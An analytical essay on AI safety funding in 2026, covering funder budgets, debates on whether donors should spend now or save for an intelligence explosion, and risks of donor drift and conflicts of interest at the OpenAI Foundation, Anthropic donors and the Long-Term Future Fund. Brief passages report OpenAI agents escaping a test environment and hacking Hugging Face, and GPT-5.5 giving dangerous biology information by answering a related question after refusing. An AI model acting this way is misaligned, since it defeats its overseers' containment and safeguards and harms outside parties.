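Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a September 2026 update, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI grantmaking reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

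Other funders are growing too. Manifund, a platform that raises and distributes money for AI safety projects, covers 13 of them in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
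| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

These figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. They are rough because many are guesses based on public information, and some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November 1. Without the foundation's grants, the 2026 total is $1.6 billion.

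### Why Coefficient Giving sped up

The head of Coefficient's AI grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, because of rapid technical progress, AI that can write software largely on its own, and the fast-growing revenue of AI companies. Coefficient also expects much more charitable money to enter the field and wants organizations to be ready to use it. According to the update, money is worth more to these organizations today than in two years because they "need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans."

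Suppose a research group can double its budget every year without hiring badly. If it spends $5 million in 2026, it can make good use of $40 million in 2029. If a donor gives it another $5 million in 2026, and it can absorb that much, it can make good use of $80 million in 2029. The early $5 million would then let the group use an extra $40 million from later donors.

jefftk (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, made this argument a year earlier. He usually gives away half his income, but was thinking of dipping into his savings because employees of the AI company Anthropic might soon have billions to donate. At the time, a prediction market put the median date for Anthropic's stock market listing at June 2027, and a valuation of $300 billion was under discussion. The company listed seven months before that date, at five times that value.

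Part of the rise in Coefficient's figures comes from multi-year grants. It has promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organization. The recipients will probably spend much of this year's billion in 2027 or later, but they can hire now because they know they will be able to pay salaries.

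Coefficient has also cut its own delays. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million toward an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, which saves time but removes some of the checks on bad grants. Coefficient still turns down many good proposals, and its main limit now is staff time.

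Fast growth can strain a grantmaker. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, long financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. According to Manifund, the head of the organization that runs the fund admitted to "confusion and uncertainty", delays, and some recommended grants that the organization never arranged. This was also the fund's first round with a second large donor, so the amount of money was probably not the only cause of these problems.

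One team at Coefficient plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others spread their work across earlier and later arrival dates. Coefficient thinks most of its grants would be worth making even if transformative AI takes much longer.

### The money expected from Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public on November 19, 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) breaks down a TechCrunch estimate that charity could receive about $156 billion at a share price of $95. A fund set up by the company holds 5 percent of its shares, worth about $80 billion at that price. Employees have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. The estimate leaves out the co-founders' separate pledges, which they can revoke.

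All of this is in shares, so each $1 change in the price moves the total by about $1.6 billion. At the offer price of $83, the total would be about $136 billion.

Little of this money is available yet, because most shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders up to a year. The company's fund has no timetable for giving its shares away. Many employees will probably use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity. Donors give to the account irrevocably and later recommend grants from it. They get their tax deduction at once but have no deadline for passing the money on.

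Nobody knows how much of any charitable windfall from Anthropic's IPO will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same donors. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although Soskis expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

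In July 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who has long criticized large-scale philanthropy, debated how fast donors would give away money from AI. In the transcript, Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors have perhaps $400 billion for charity between them. He thinks they might spend about 10 percent of it, or $40 billion, a year. Reich replies that rich people have usually given only 1 or 1.5 percent a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion.

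If AI safety received 5 percent of Berger's $40 billion, its funding would roughly double, but 5 percent of Reich's lower figure would increase it by only 11 to 16 percent. A donor who holds back because they expect others to pay for everything soon is relying heavily on Berger's estimate.

Reich worries that donor-advised funds will hold the money for years. Berger answers that on average they pay out around 20 percent a year, far more than private foundations do. Reich doesn't trust the average, because some donors empty their accounts quickly while others leave the money there for a lifetime, and the industry doesn't publish figures for each account.

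But Reich also thinks people who expect powerful AI soon have a special reason to give quickly. If AI brings material abundance in 10 or 20 years, fewer causes will need charity by then. He says the newly rich at Anthropic will spend fast if they have "the courage of their convictions".

### MacAskill's case for saving

MacAskill starts from similar expectations but draws the opposite conclusion. In Forethought's late July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson informally discuss unfinished research. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so progress becomes extremely fast.

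He thinks the stock market hasn't priced this in, so he expects investors who prepare for it to earn extraordinary returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times their money. He also rejects the idea that donors have to finish spending before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the mental work people do. He thinks they should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion.

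MacAskill argues that donors will be able to buy far more with their money once transformative AI arrives. A shortage of trained researchers limits how fast they can usefully spend today, but if AI systems can do the same research, donors can pay for the equivalent of thousands more researchers almost at once. He would direct this work to defenses against biological weapons, computer security, methods for seeing how AI systems reach their answers, and neglected branches of philosophy. He also expects "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt to the new prices faster than large institutions do.

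MacAskill and Davidson discuss several objections to their own argument. Other donors might use new money to fund the best projects first, or a richer world might offer fewer good projects. Heavy spending could attract grifters, and donors' values could drift while they save.

MacAskill himself worries that giving away large sums well may depend on learning from the real world in steps that no amount of AI labor can shorten. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, is preparing for new donors by building a supply chain for $15 phones. AI could plan the deliveries in an afternoon, but someone still has to make the phones, ship them and find out what goes wrong. This objection is much weaker for mathematics or computer security, where researchers can do and check most of the work on computers.

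He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can put all their money into today's best projects without running out of them.

### Manifund's reply

Manifund, which had seen a draft of MacAskill's research, replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to the reply, MacAskill estimated in the draft that a large donor might want to give about 5 percent of his charitable budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks it should be 30 to 50 percent. For a donor with $10 billion, that would mean giving $3 billion to $5 billion instead of $500 million.

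Over the nearly three and a half years from August 2026, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5 percent of the original sum a year, and Manifund's is 9 to 15 percent. A private foundation couldn't legally spend as little as MacAskill suggests, because the minimum payout rate would require it to spend roughly 17 percent over that period, and more if its investments grew. A donor who wants to wait has to keep the money himself or use something like a donor-advised fund.

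Manifund accepts that AI investments might do very well, but points out that other donors who care about AI own them too. Suppose a donor could provide half of all funding this year by giving $1 billion. If he waits until his money grows tenfold, he will have $10 billion. But Manifund expects other donors to have $100 billion a year to give, and if that also grows tenfold, his $10 billion will be about 1 percent of the total.

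Those numbers are probably too dramatic, because $100 billion a year is more than twice Berger's estimate for all causes together. If AI safety gets a tenth of Berger's $40 billion, and that grows tenfold, the donor's $10 billion would be a fifth of the total, which is still much less than half. The fall happens because other donors will be able to sell shares that they can't sell today. Rising share prices don't cause it, since they multiply everyone's money equally.

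Manifund also assumes that a donor's effect is proportional to his share of the funding. This fits a contest such as an election, where each side's money partly cancels the other's, but it fits research badly, because it would mean that scientists with a trillion dollars a year discover no more than scientists with $2 billion. The argument is therefore weaker the more a donor wants to fund research.

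Manifund also worries that people may have little influence left by the time MacAskill wants to spend. He suggests that a donor could eventually put an AI that shares human values in charge of a foundation, and Manifund answers that this sounds like letting AI take over. Waiting for a trustworthy AI to spend money on making AI trustworthy is somewhat circular, although the same AI could still help with other problems, such as preventing pandemics.

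The two sides are closer than their percentages suggest. MacAskill supports funding today's good opportunities, which he estimates at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also thinks the best use of money will often be to spend it now on things that help donors give more, and more effectively, later. Manifund replies that most ordinary grants already do this, because they show donors what works and start organizations that need years to grow. If so, much of what MacAskill favors would look like Coefficient's current program.

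Manifund thinks donors could easily spend more than hundreds of millions, and cites the $20 billion it expects people to spend on the 2026 American election. That figure shows that it's possible to spend a lot on elections, but it doesn't show that another billion would do much good. Foundations and donor-advised funds also can't legally pay for candidates' campaigns, so donors would have to use their own money. Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own grant program, so it has an interest in the answer.

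### Dickens's model

In May, Dickens (2026) published a simple model in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*. He had earned a lot of money at a technology startup, put much of it into a donor-advised fund, and wanted to know how much to give each year.

He assumes that his money will stop mattering after "the singularity", his term for the point when AI transforms everything, and that if he knew the date, he should give the same amount every year until then. Early gifts have more time to compound, while later gifts benefit from better information, and he isn't sure which matters more.

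If the singularity were five years away, he would give 20 percent of his starting sum each year. If it were ten years away, he would give 10 percent. If he thinks the two dates are equally likely, he splits the money in half and follows one plan with each half. He then gives 15 percent of the starting sum a year for five years (10 percent from one half and 5 percent from the other), followed by 5 percent a year for another five if the singularity hasn't happened.

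If transformative AI arrives after five years, the funder will have spent 75 percent of the money, and the rest will be useless. If it doesn't, he will still have a quarter left for the second five years.

The same method works for any set of dates. If P(t) is the chance that the singularity comes in year t, then

share of the starting sum to give in year T = sum of P(t) / t, over every year t from T onward

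In the example, that is 0.5/5 + 0.5/10, or 15 percent, in each of the first five years. Dickens applied the method to two probability curves with a median of seven years and found that in both cases he should give around 20 percent at first, then less each year. He recommends recalculating before each gift, because a year without a singularity is new information.

Someone who knew the date was seven years away would give only 14 percent a year. Uncertainty raises the figure because an early date speeds up giving more than a late date slows it. If the date is equally likely to be 3.5 or 14 years away, the corresponding rates are 29 and 7 percent a year, which average 18 percent.

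In one of his two versions, the singularity can't happen for at least three years, so there is no risk that money held for one more year will become useless. He still gives about 20 percent in the first year because he assumes, rather than derives, a rule of spreading gifts evenly.

He left out investment returns because he expects about 5 percent a year after inflation, which would hardly change the result. A reader objected that funds specializing in AI shares might earn 50 to 100 percent a year. The reader reasoned that if AI, robotics and computer chips grow from 3 percent of the world's capital today to nearly all of it, an investor who simply holds them will make about 30 times his money.

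Dickens answered that other investors can also see how well these funds have done, so prices probably already reflect it. Shares that do especially well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterward. He thinks AI may still be a good investment, but wants a reason to believe that other investors are wrong. MacAskill has to answer the same objection. A donor who is right about AI could also misjudge which companies will profit from it.

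### An older model and its mistake

In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more elaborate model, in which a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and divides it each year between research and influence over AI developers. Both make the world better prepared for AGI. As preparation increases, the chance of a good outcome rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Cook and Corlouer used a computer program to search for the spending schedule that made a good outcome most likely.

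They concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, when actual spending was at most 3 percent. In a middle case, the best rate was about 12 percent a year for the rest of the decade. If AGI was likely to arrive around 2030 and was hard to make safe, the best rate was about 35 percent.

Philip Trammell, the economist who estimated a drift rate of 0.5 percent, thought the approach was largely right for someone who controls the whole field's budget. With several large donors, the problem becomes a game in which each has to consider how the others will react. He also found an error in how Cook and Corlouer modeled a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI after which the funder spends everything left. The value of money spent after the alarm seemed to depend on the unit of currency, so counting the same budget in dollars instead of millions of dollars could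 change the answer. He considered the numerical results unreliable. Cook and Corlouer replied that the error shouldn't affect their main results, which assumed no spending after the alarm.

The model is now mainly of historical interest because timelines and budgets have changed. The paper named the FTX Foundation as one of the field's crucial funders, but the foundation's money disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Charities that plan around Anthropic's shares also depend on one company's fortunes. Trammell's point about several donors matters more now, and Manifund's reply to MacAskill is largely a version of it.

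### Applying the break-even rule

By the rule in the previous section, waiting is better only if the investment return r is greater than the drift rate h plus d. Suppose a donor's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is seven years away, like Dickens's, and the donor thinks it is equally likely to arrive in each year that it hasn't already. The chance is then a little over 9 percent a year. If money becomes useless when transformative AI arrives, d is about 10 percent in the model, even if nothing else makes later grants less valuable.

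With a 5 percent return, the donor should spend now, whether the drift rate is zero or 2 percent. The answer changes with MacAskill's returns. The table shows the expected value of a dollar held for three years, compared with a dollar spent today. It assumes a drift rate of 1 percent and that money is useless once transformative AI arrives. In the last column, other donors' giving triples over those years and a dollar's effect falls in proportion.

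| Return after inflation | Value of a dollar held for three years | If other giving triples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent a year | $0.83 | $0.28 |
| Tenfold in seven years (39 percent a year) | $1.93 | $0.64 |
| A hundredfold in seven years (93 percent a year) | $5.19 | $1.73 |

Funding could triple, since the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. But a dollar's effect would probably fall by less than two thirds, because a growing field also produces more projects worth funding. At the lower end of MacAskill's range, whether to wait or spend therefore depends largely on what other donors do.

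The table also assumes steady gains. If AI shares rise for years before AGI, a donor can sell them and spend the money in time. But if investors recognize what is happening only when AGI arrives, most of the gain comes then, and it is useful only if money still has value. MacAskill's case for high returns is therefore much stronger if he is also right that AGI isn't a deadline.

Suppose the donor instead holds the money until transformative AI arrives and spends it then. With a 5 percent return and 1 percent drift, a dollar will have grown to about $1.70 on average, counting only money that still serves the donor's aims. Waiting is better if a dollar will be at least 60 percent as useful after the arrival as it is today. If the donor holds AI shares that also jump tenfold on arrival, that threshold falls to 6 percent. Manifund in effect argues that a dollar's usefulness would fall about as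 much as the shares rose, because so many other donors own them.

A large donor would fund worse projects if he spent everything at once, and in Ramsey's model his best payout rate is h + d. Here that is 11 percent a year. If the fund doesn't grow, he would spend about 31 percent of it by the end of 2029, which is near the bottom of Manifund's range. Spending MacAskill's 5 percent by then would be best only if h + d were about 1.5 percent a year, which is less than some estimates of drift alone. MacAskill can still defend his figure if a dollar will do more good later than now, since that makes d negative. Cheap AI researchers might have that effect, but only if people can still direct them.

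How soon to spend depends largely on what the money is for. A grant to find out whether an AI system is deceiving its developers has to produce results before someone builds a system too powerful to correct. A grant to protect people from engineered viruses, or to spread the benefits of AI more widely, could still be useful for years afterward. A donor who cares about both can spend quickly on preventing an AI catastrophe and save some money for the problems that would follow if the world avoids one. Most of the billion dollars that Coefficient plans to commit this year is for urgent work.

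## Who controls AI safety money, and how it could drift

Most AI safety donors are alive, and many expect transformative AI within ten years. Institutions drift slowly enough that it matters little over so short a time. If a fund has a 0.5 percent chance each year of leaving its original aims, the chance over three years is 1.5 percent. At 2 percent a year, it is 6 percent. At 10 percent, the rate for small samples of individual effective altruists, it is 27 percent. The individual rate is relevant because a small number of people control most of the money for AI safety. They can change their minds, break a promise to give, or hesitate to fund work that would lower the value of their shares.

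### Living donors who change their minds

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through their private foundation, Good Ventures. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the foundation has no staff, and the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded. They can therefore redirect the largest source of AI safety money without persuading an outside board.

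In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, and research on whether digital minds could have feelings. It also stopped funding organizations tied to the rationalist community, a movement concerned with clear thinking and AI risk, such as the online forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, wrote that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that many organizations got about 80 percent of their budgets from it. If Good Ventures stopped funding one of these organizations, it would have to replace that money or shrink to about a fifth of its size.

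Strictly speaking, this wasn't mission drift, because the foundation was following its living founders' new views. But that doesn't help the organizations that lose their funding. Coefficient has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' last dollar for AI safety, partly because Good Ventures won't or can't fund some of them.

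A living donor can also change course again. In 2026 Moskovitz paid for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round. Manifund also lists him among the funders of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which evaluators rank projects and donors share the cost. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, also runs the organization behind LessWrong, and the evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Two years after withdrawing, Moskovitz was at least willing to let the leaders of those organizations advise him, though he may still not want to fund the organizations, since his money goes to the projects being assessed.

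### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. A restructuring completed in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of a for-profit company. The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, says it ended the year with $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion.

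Whether this counts as drift depends on what people think OpenAI's founding aim was. Its stated mission remains to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI says the nonprofit still controls the company. But the charity's wealth now depends almost entirely on the commercial success of a company whose products its grantees may need to criticize.

OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation also have almost identical boards. Bret Taylor signed *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) as chair of OpenAI's board and *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) as chair of the foundation's. If a grantee's findings led to a law that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the foundation would lose about $1.4 billion, which is more than it planned to give away in 2026.

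The Ford Foundation also began with stock in its founder's company, but its shares carried no votes, and it eventually sold them all. Federal law generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to 20 percent of a company's voting stock. It also generally requires a private foundation to pay out 5 percent of its assets each year, which would be about $8.4 billion on assets of $167 billion. The OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation, so it doesn't have to follow either rule.

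The OpenAI Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion, but it gave no time frame, according to WDBO, an Orlando radio station. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes the 2026 budget as an early part of that sum. At $1 billion a year, spending it all would take 25 years, and if transformative AI arrived in seven, the foundation would have spent $7 billion by then. Spending will probably speed up as the foundation hires more staff. But according to Manifund, the $1 billion goal includes grants the foundation has approved but not yet paid. By late September it had approved more than $750 million and paid nearly $200 million. By early December it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid several hundred million dollars, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tax filing.

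Some of the money has gone to causes far from AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). In June, its "AI resilience" program, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for work on pandemics, computer security and the safety of AI models. The foundation's mission is broad enough to cover all of this, much as the Ford Foundation's charter was. The foundation could protect OpenAI without breaking any rule by funding popular work first and delaying grants that might hurt the company. Outsiders can't check for this until the foundation publishes a full list of its AI grants.

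One grant is mildly reassuring. The foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new diseases in wastewater and nasal swabs. A separate team at SecureBio tests AI models for several companies, including OpenAI. In April, while the foundation was still considering the grant, that team published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reporting that the model sometimes seemed to refuse a dangerous biology question but then gave the same information by answering a closely related one. The foundation still made the grant, and it got no formal say over what SecureBio publishes. However, this account comes from SecureBio itself, and its staff worry that they could slowly become more generous toward a funder without anyone asking them to.

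### Donors who own AI shares

Anthropic's founders and employees will have a similar conflict when they give. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of Anthropic shares and pays $5 million for a campaign for stricter testing rules. If the campaign succeeds and lowers the share price by 1 percent, the donor loses another $10 million. Even a donor who plans to give everything away has a reason to hesitate, because that $10 million could have gone to another charity.

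A donor can also favor the company without thinking about money. Technical research may make AI products safer and easier to sell, while a campaign to stop companies from building more powerful systems threatens their whole business. Critics fear that Anthropic money will go overwhelmingly to research. That may well happen, but many employees joined Anthropic because they believed in its approach, and they might make the same grants even if they owned no shares.

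Money from outside the AI industry has already paid for some scrutiny of it. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient had given Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, so Coefficient could fund Redwood without depending on OpenAI's success.

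Control of AI safety money may change as AI fortunes replace older ones. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said it doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between the two companies. Berger can say this more easily while Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money.

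The Next Web also argues that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for scrutinizing AI just as the need for scrutiny grew. Whether the need would grow depends on why the shares fell. If AI progress had stalled, the danger would probably have receded too. But if an AI system had caused a disaster, safety organizations would lose money when people needed them most. In a boom, at least, the money grows along with the technology, which is roughly what a safety funder should want.

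### Pledges that donors can break

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. When investors valued the company at $380 billion, those pledges were worth about $37.8 billion. The company has since gone public at about four times that valuation, so the pledges could now be worth around $150 billion, or somewhat less if later share sales have diluted the founders' stakes.

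None of these pledges is legally binding. American courts sometimes enforce a written promise to a particular charity, especially if the charity has already spent money because of it. But a general promise to give money away names no charity that could sue. J. Howard Pew's charter had a similar weakness because it named aims without naming recipients, though he had at least handed over the money.

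A founder who wanted to be bound could sign a contract with a named charity or transfer shares now. Shares in a donor-advised fund can't return to the donor, although the donor may leave them there for decades. A founder who has only pledged could therefore drift at two points, before giving the money to such a fund and before recommending where it should go. At least until the founder gives the money up, a charity that hires staff on the strength of the pledge risks a shortfall if the founder has a change of mind or the share price falls.

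### Closing the Long-Term Future Fund

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund faced the question of donor intent in August 2026, when they decided to leave. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement of that name, had started the fund in 2017 to pool money from many donors. Since then the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, mostly to individuals and small projects. Its managers generally chose grants part-time and worked mainly on research or running organizations.

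In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the fund's managers writes that donors had trusted them to make sure the money served its intended purposes, so they thought it right to close the fund when they left.

They left for several reasons. Few others made AI safety grants in 2017, but several large programs now do. The manager also thought the field needed people who notice neglected ideas more than it needed people to read applications, and that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund. Some of the managers had found projects they considered more useful, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

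The fund's host had influenced its grants too. The grants this manager liked best often went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to politics, which made them legally complicated or risky for the Centre's reputation. They took a lot of time, and the manager began "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". The extra work was enough to steer the fund toward simpler grants, without anyone ordering it to change its aims. The manager considers this a reasonable trade-off for the Centre, and understands that the Centre is working on ways to make such grants easier.

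The organization that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund has also set limits, saying it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In 2026 it asked nine outside organizations to comment on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It later had to correct its messages, which had wrongly suggested that these organizations could veto the grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers assigned about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where some of the managers are evaluators. The other $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and the same host as the old fund. The managers chose not to pass on the old name because they thought its reputation rested on particular people's judgment and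 that the new team should earn its own.

This is close to the reasoning of John Olin, who trusted people he knew and thought an institution couldn't pass that trust on to strangers. But a quarter of the money went to a new team whose judgment the donors had never had a chance to assess. The managers defend this by arguing that small projects still need somewhere to apply without an introduction, and that a fund can't build a record without money. The new fund's stated scope is narrower, since the old one covered the long-term future in general, but the old one had funded mostly AI work for several years.

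Most of this fund's donors are presumably alive, unlike Olin when his trustees closed his foundation, so the managers could have let each donor choose between the two uses or asked larger donors what they wanted. The managers describe discussing the money among themselves but don't mention asking the donors.

Sending money through Lightcone Commons also created a conflict of interest. Habryka managed the old fund, started the new platform and evaluates projects on it. Lightcone agreed to waive its 5 percent fee, about $100,000 on the roughly $2 million the fund contributed. One reader welcomed this but thought the fee mattered less than the fact that evaluators in such a small field will inevitably send money to friends and former colleagues. The reader found this acceptable as long as everyone recognized it. But donors can't judge how serious the bias is unless they know who ranked each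 project and how that person is connected to it. By November 1, Lightcone hadn't even published a list of the projects it had funded.

The managers were loyal but also slow to give the money away. According to Manifund, the fund gave away $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the money left when the fund closed would have lasted three years. For a donor who believed that AI might soon transform the world, the delay was probably a bigger failure than any change of purpose.

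### What carries over from Ford, Pew and Olin

The slow replacement of trustees, which mattered most at Ford and Pew, is a minor risk for a funder that plans to spend its money within ten years, because its founders will probably still be in charge at the end. Choosing the right people matters as much as it did at the Olin Foundation, but a fund run by a few busy people can lose all of them in one year, as the Long-Term Future Fund did.

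A broad purpose lets an organization change as much as the Ford Foundation did, and the change can come faster. The foundation took about 30 years to move from local charity in Michigan to voter registration in Cleveland. OpenAI became a huge business in ten years while keeping the same mission.

The largest difference between Olin and AI donors is how their money relates to their cause. Olin made his fortune in business and paid people to defend business, so his interests matched his beliefs. A donor who made a fortune in AI and pays people to find its dangers has interests that conflict with the grants. At Pew, people who had spent their careers at Sun Oil would have found it much harder than the later managers did to pay for campaigns that oil companies opposed. Olin feared strangers because they might not share his beliefs, but an AI donor may need some strangers because they don't have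 the donor's stock holdings or friends.

### Ways to limit the risk

Coefficient has tried to remove one conflict of interest by giving shares away. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI or biosecurity, and in October 2026 it announced that by default neither it nor Good Ventures would keep a stake in them. Manifund reports that the shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, so that Coefficient's AI policy grants don't affect its own wealth. Coefficient expects to invest several hundred million dollars in such companies before the end of 2027.

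This is a good idea with one weakness. Coefficient Giving (2026) also gives the malaria charity cash, including $212 million in August for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the charity's shares earn $100 million, Coefficient could cut its next grant by that amount and in effect keep the profit. The separation is complete only if Coefficient ignores the shares when it decides how much the charity needs. Even so, its interest in the companies is much weaker than an owner's.

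Anthropic's donors could do something similar by giving their shares to a donor-advised fund and having the fund sell them as soon as the rules allow. The OpenAI Foundation would find this harder, because few buyers could absorb $140 billion in shares quickly. But it controls OpenAI with only about a quarter of the shares, so it could probably sell many of them over several years and stay in control, as long as its voting rights don't depend on the shares it sells.

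In Forethought's podcast, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss how donors who save their money could guard against changing their minds. A donor could irrevocably transfer the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. A donor with a 10 percent chance of losing interest each year has a 41 percent chance of doing so within five years, while a foundation with a 2 percent annual chance of drifting has a 10 percent chance over the same period. With those figures, the transfer looks sensible, at least while people the donor chose still run the foundation.

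But a donor who can't take the money back also can't correct a mistake. Charles Feeney could replace the head of Atlantic Philanthropies when he was unhappy with its spending, which a donor who had given up all control could not have done. A narrow constitution is especially risky in a field that changes this fast. A foundation bound to fund one method of making AI safe might find within three years that the method had failed, or that AI systems could do the research for almost nothing. It would then have to ask a court for permission to change, or keep spending on work it no longer believed in. A constitution that names the problem and leaves the method open avoids this, but gives the trustees more room to drift.

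Having more funders would make each donor's change of mind less damaging. Suppose each funder has a 50 percent chance of backing a good project. With four funders who judge independently, the project has a 94 percent chance of getting money from at least one. But harmful projects get more chances too. If each funder has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, that project has a 34 percent chance of getting money.

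These figures also depend on real independence, which is still rare. Coefficient expects to provide more than half of the field's money in 2026, and its main donor also paid for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work mainly in Europe and Asia, is a better example of independence. It has well over a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. That policy protects its judgment but excludes it from what may become the field's largest source of money.

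Grantees can also ask for longer commitments. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has promised €50 million over three to seven years through a new AI safety fund. Donors can still change their minds after signing a three-year grant, but the grantee will have time to look for another donor.

A closing date offers less protection here than it did for Olin, because it guards against strangers who might take over later, and most of these risks come from people already in charge. A small fund might do better to plan to close if most of its managers leave, and to announce in advance what would then happen to the money. Donors would know the plan before they gave, and the managers wouldn't have to decide alone. For the OpenAI Foundation, a date would mainly let people check its promise. If it committed to spending the $25 billion by the end of 2031, it would have to pay out about $5 billion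 a year, and anyone could see within a year or two whether it was on schedule.
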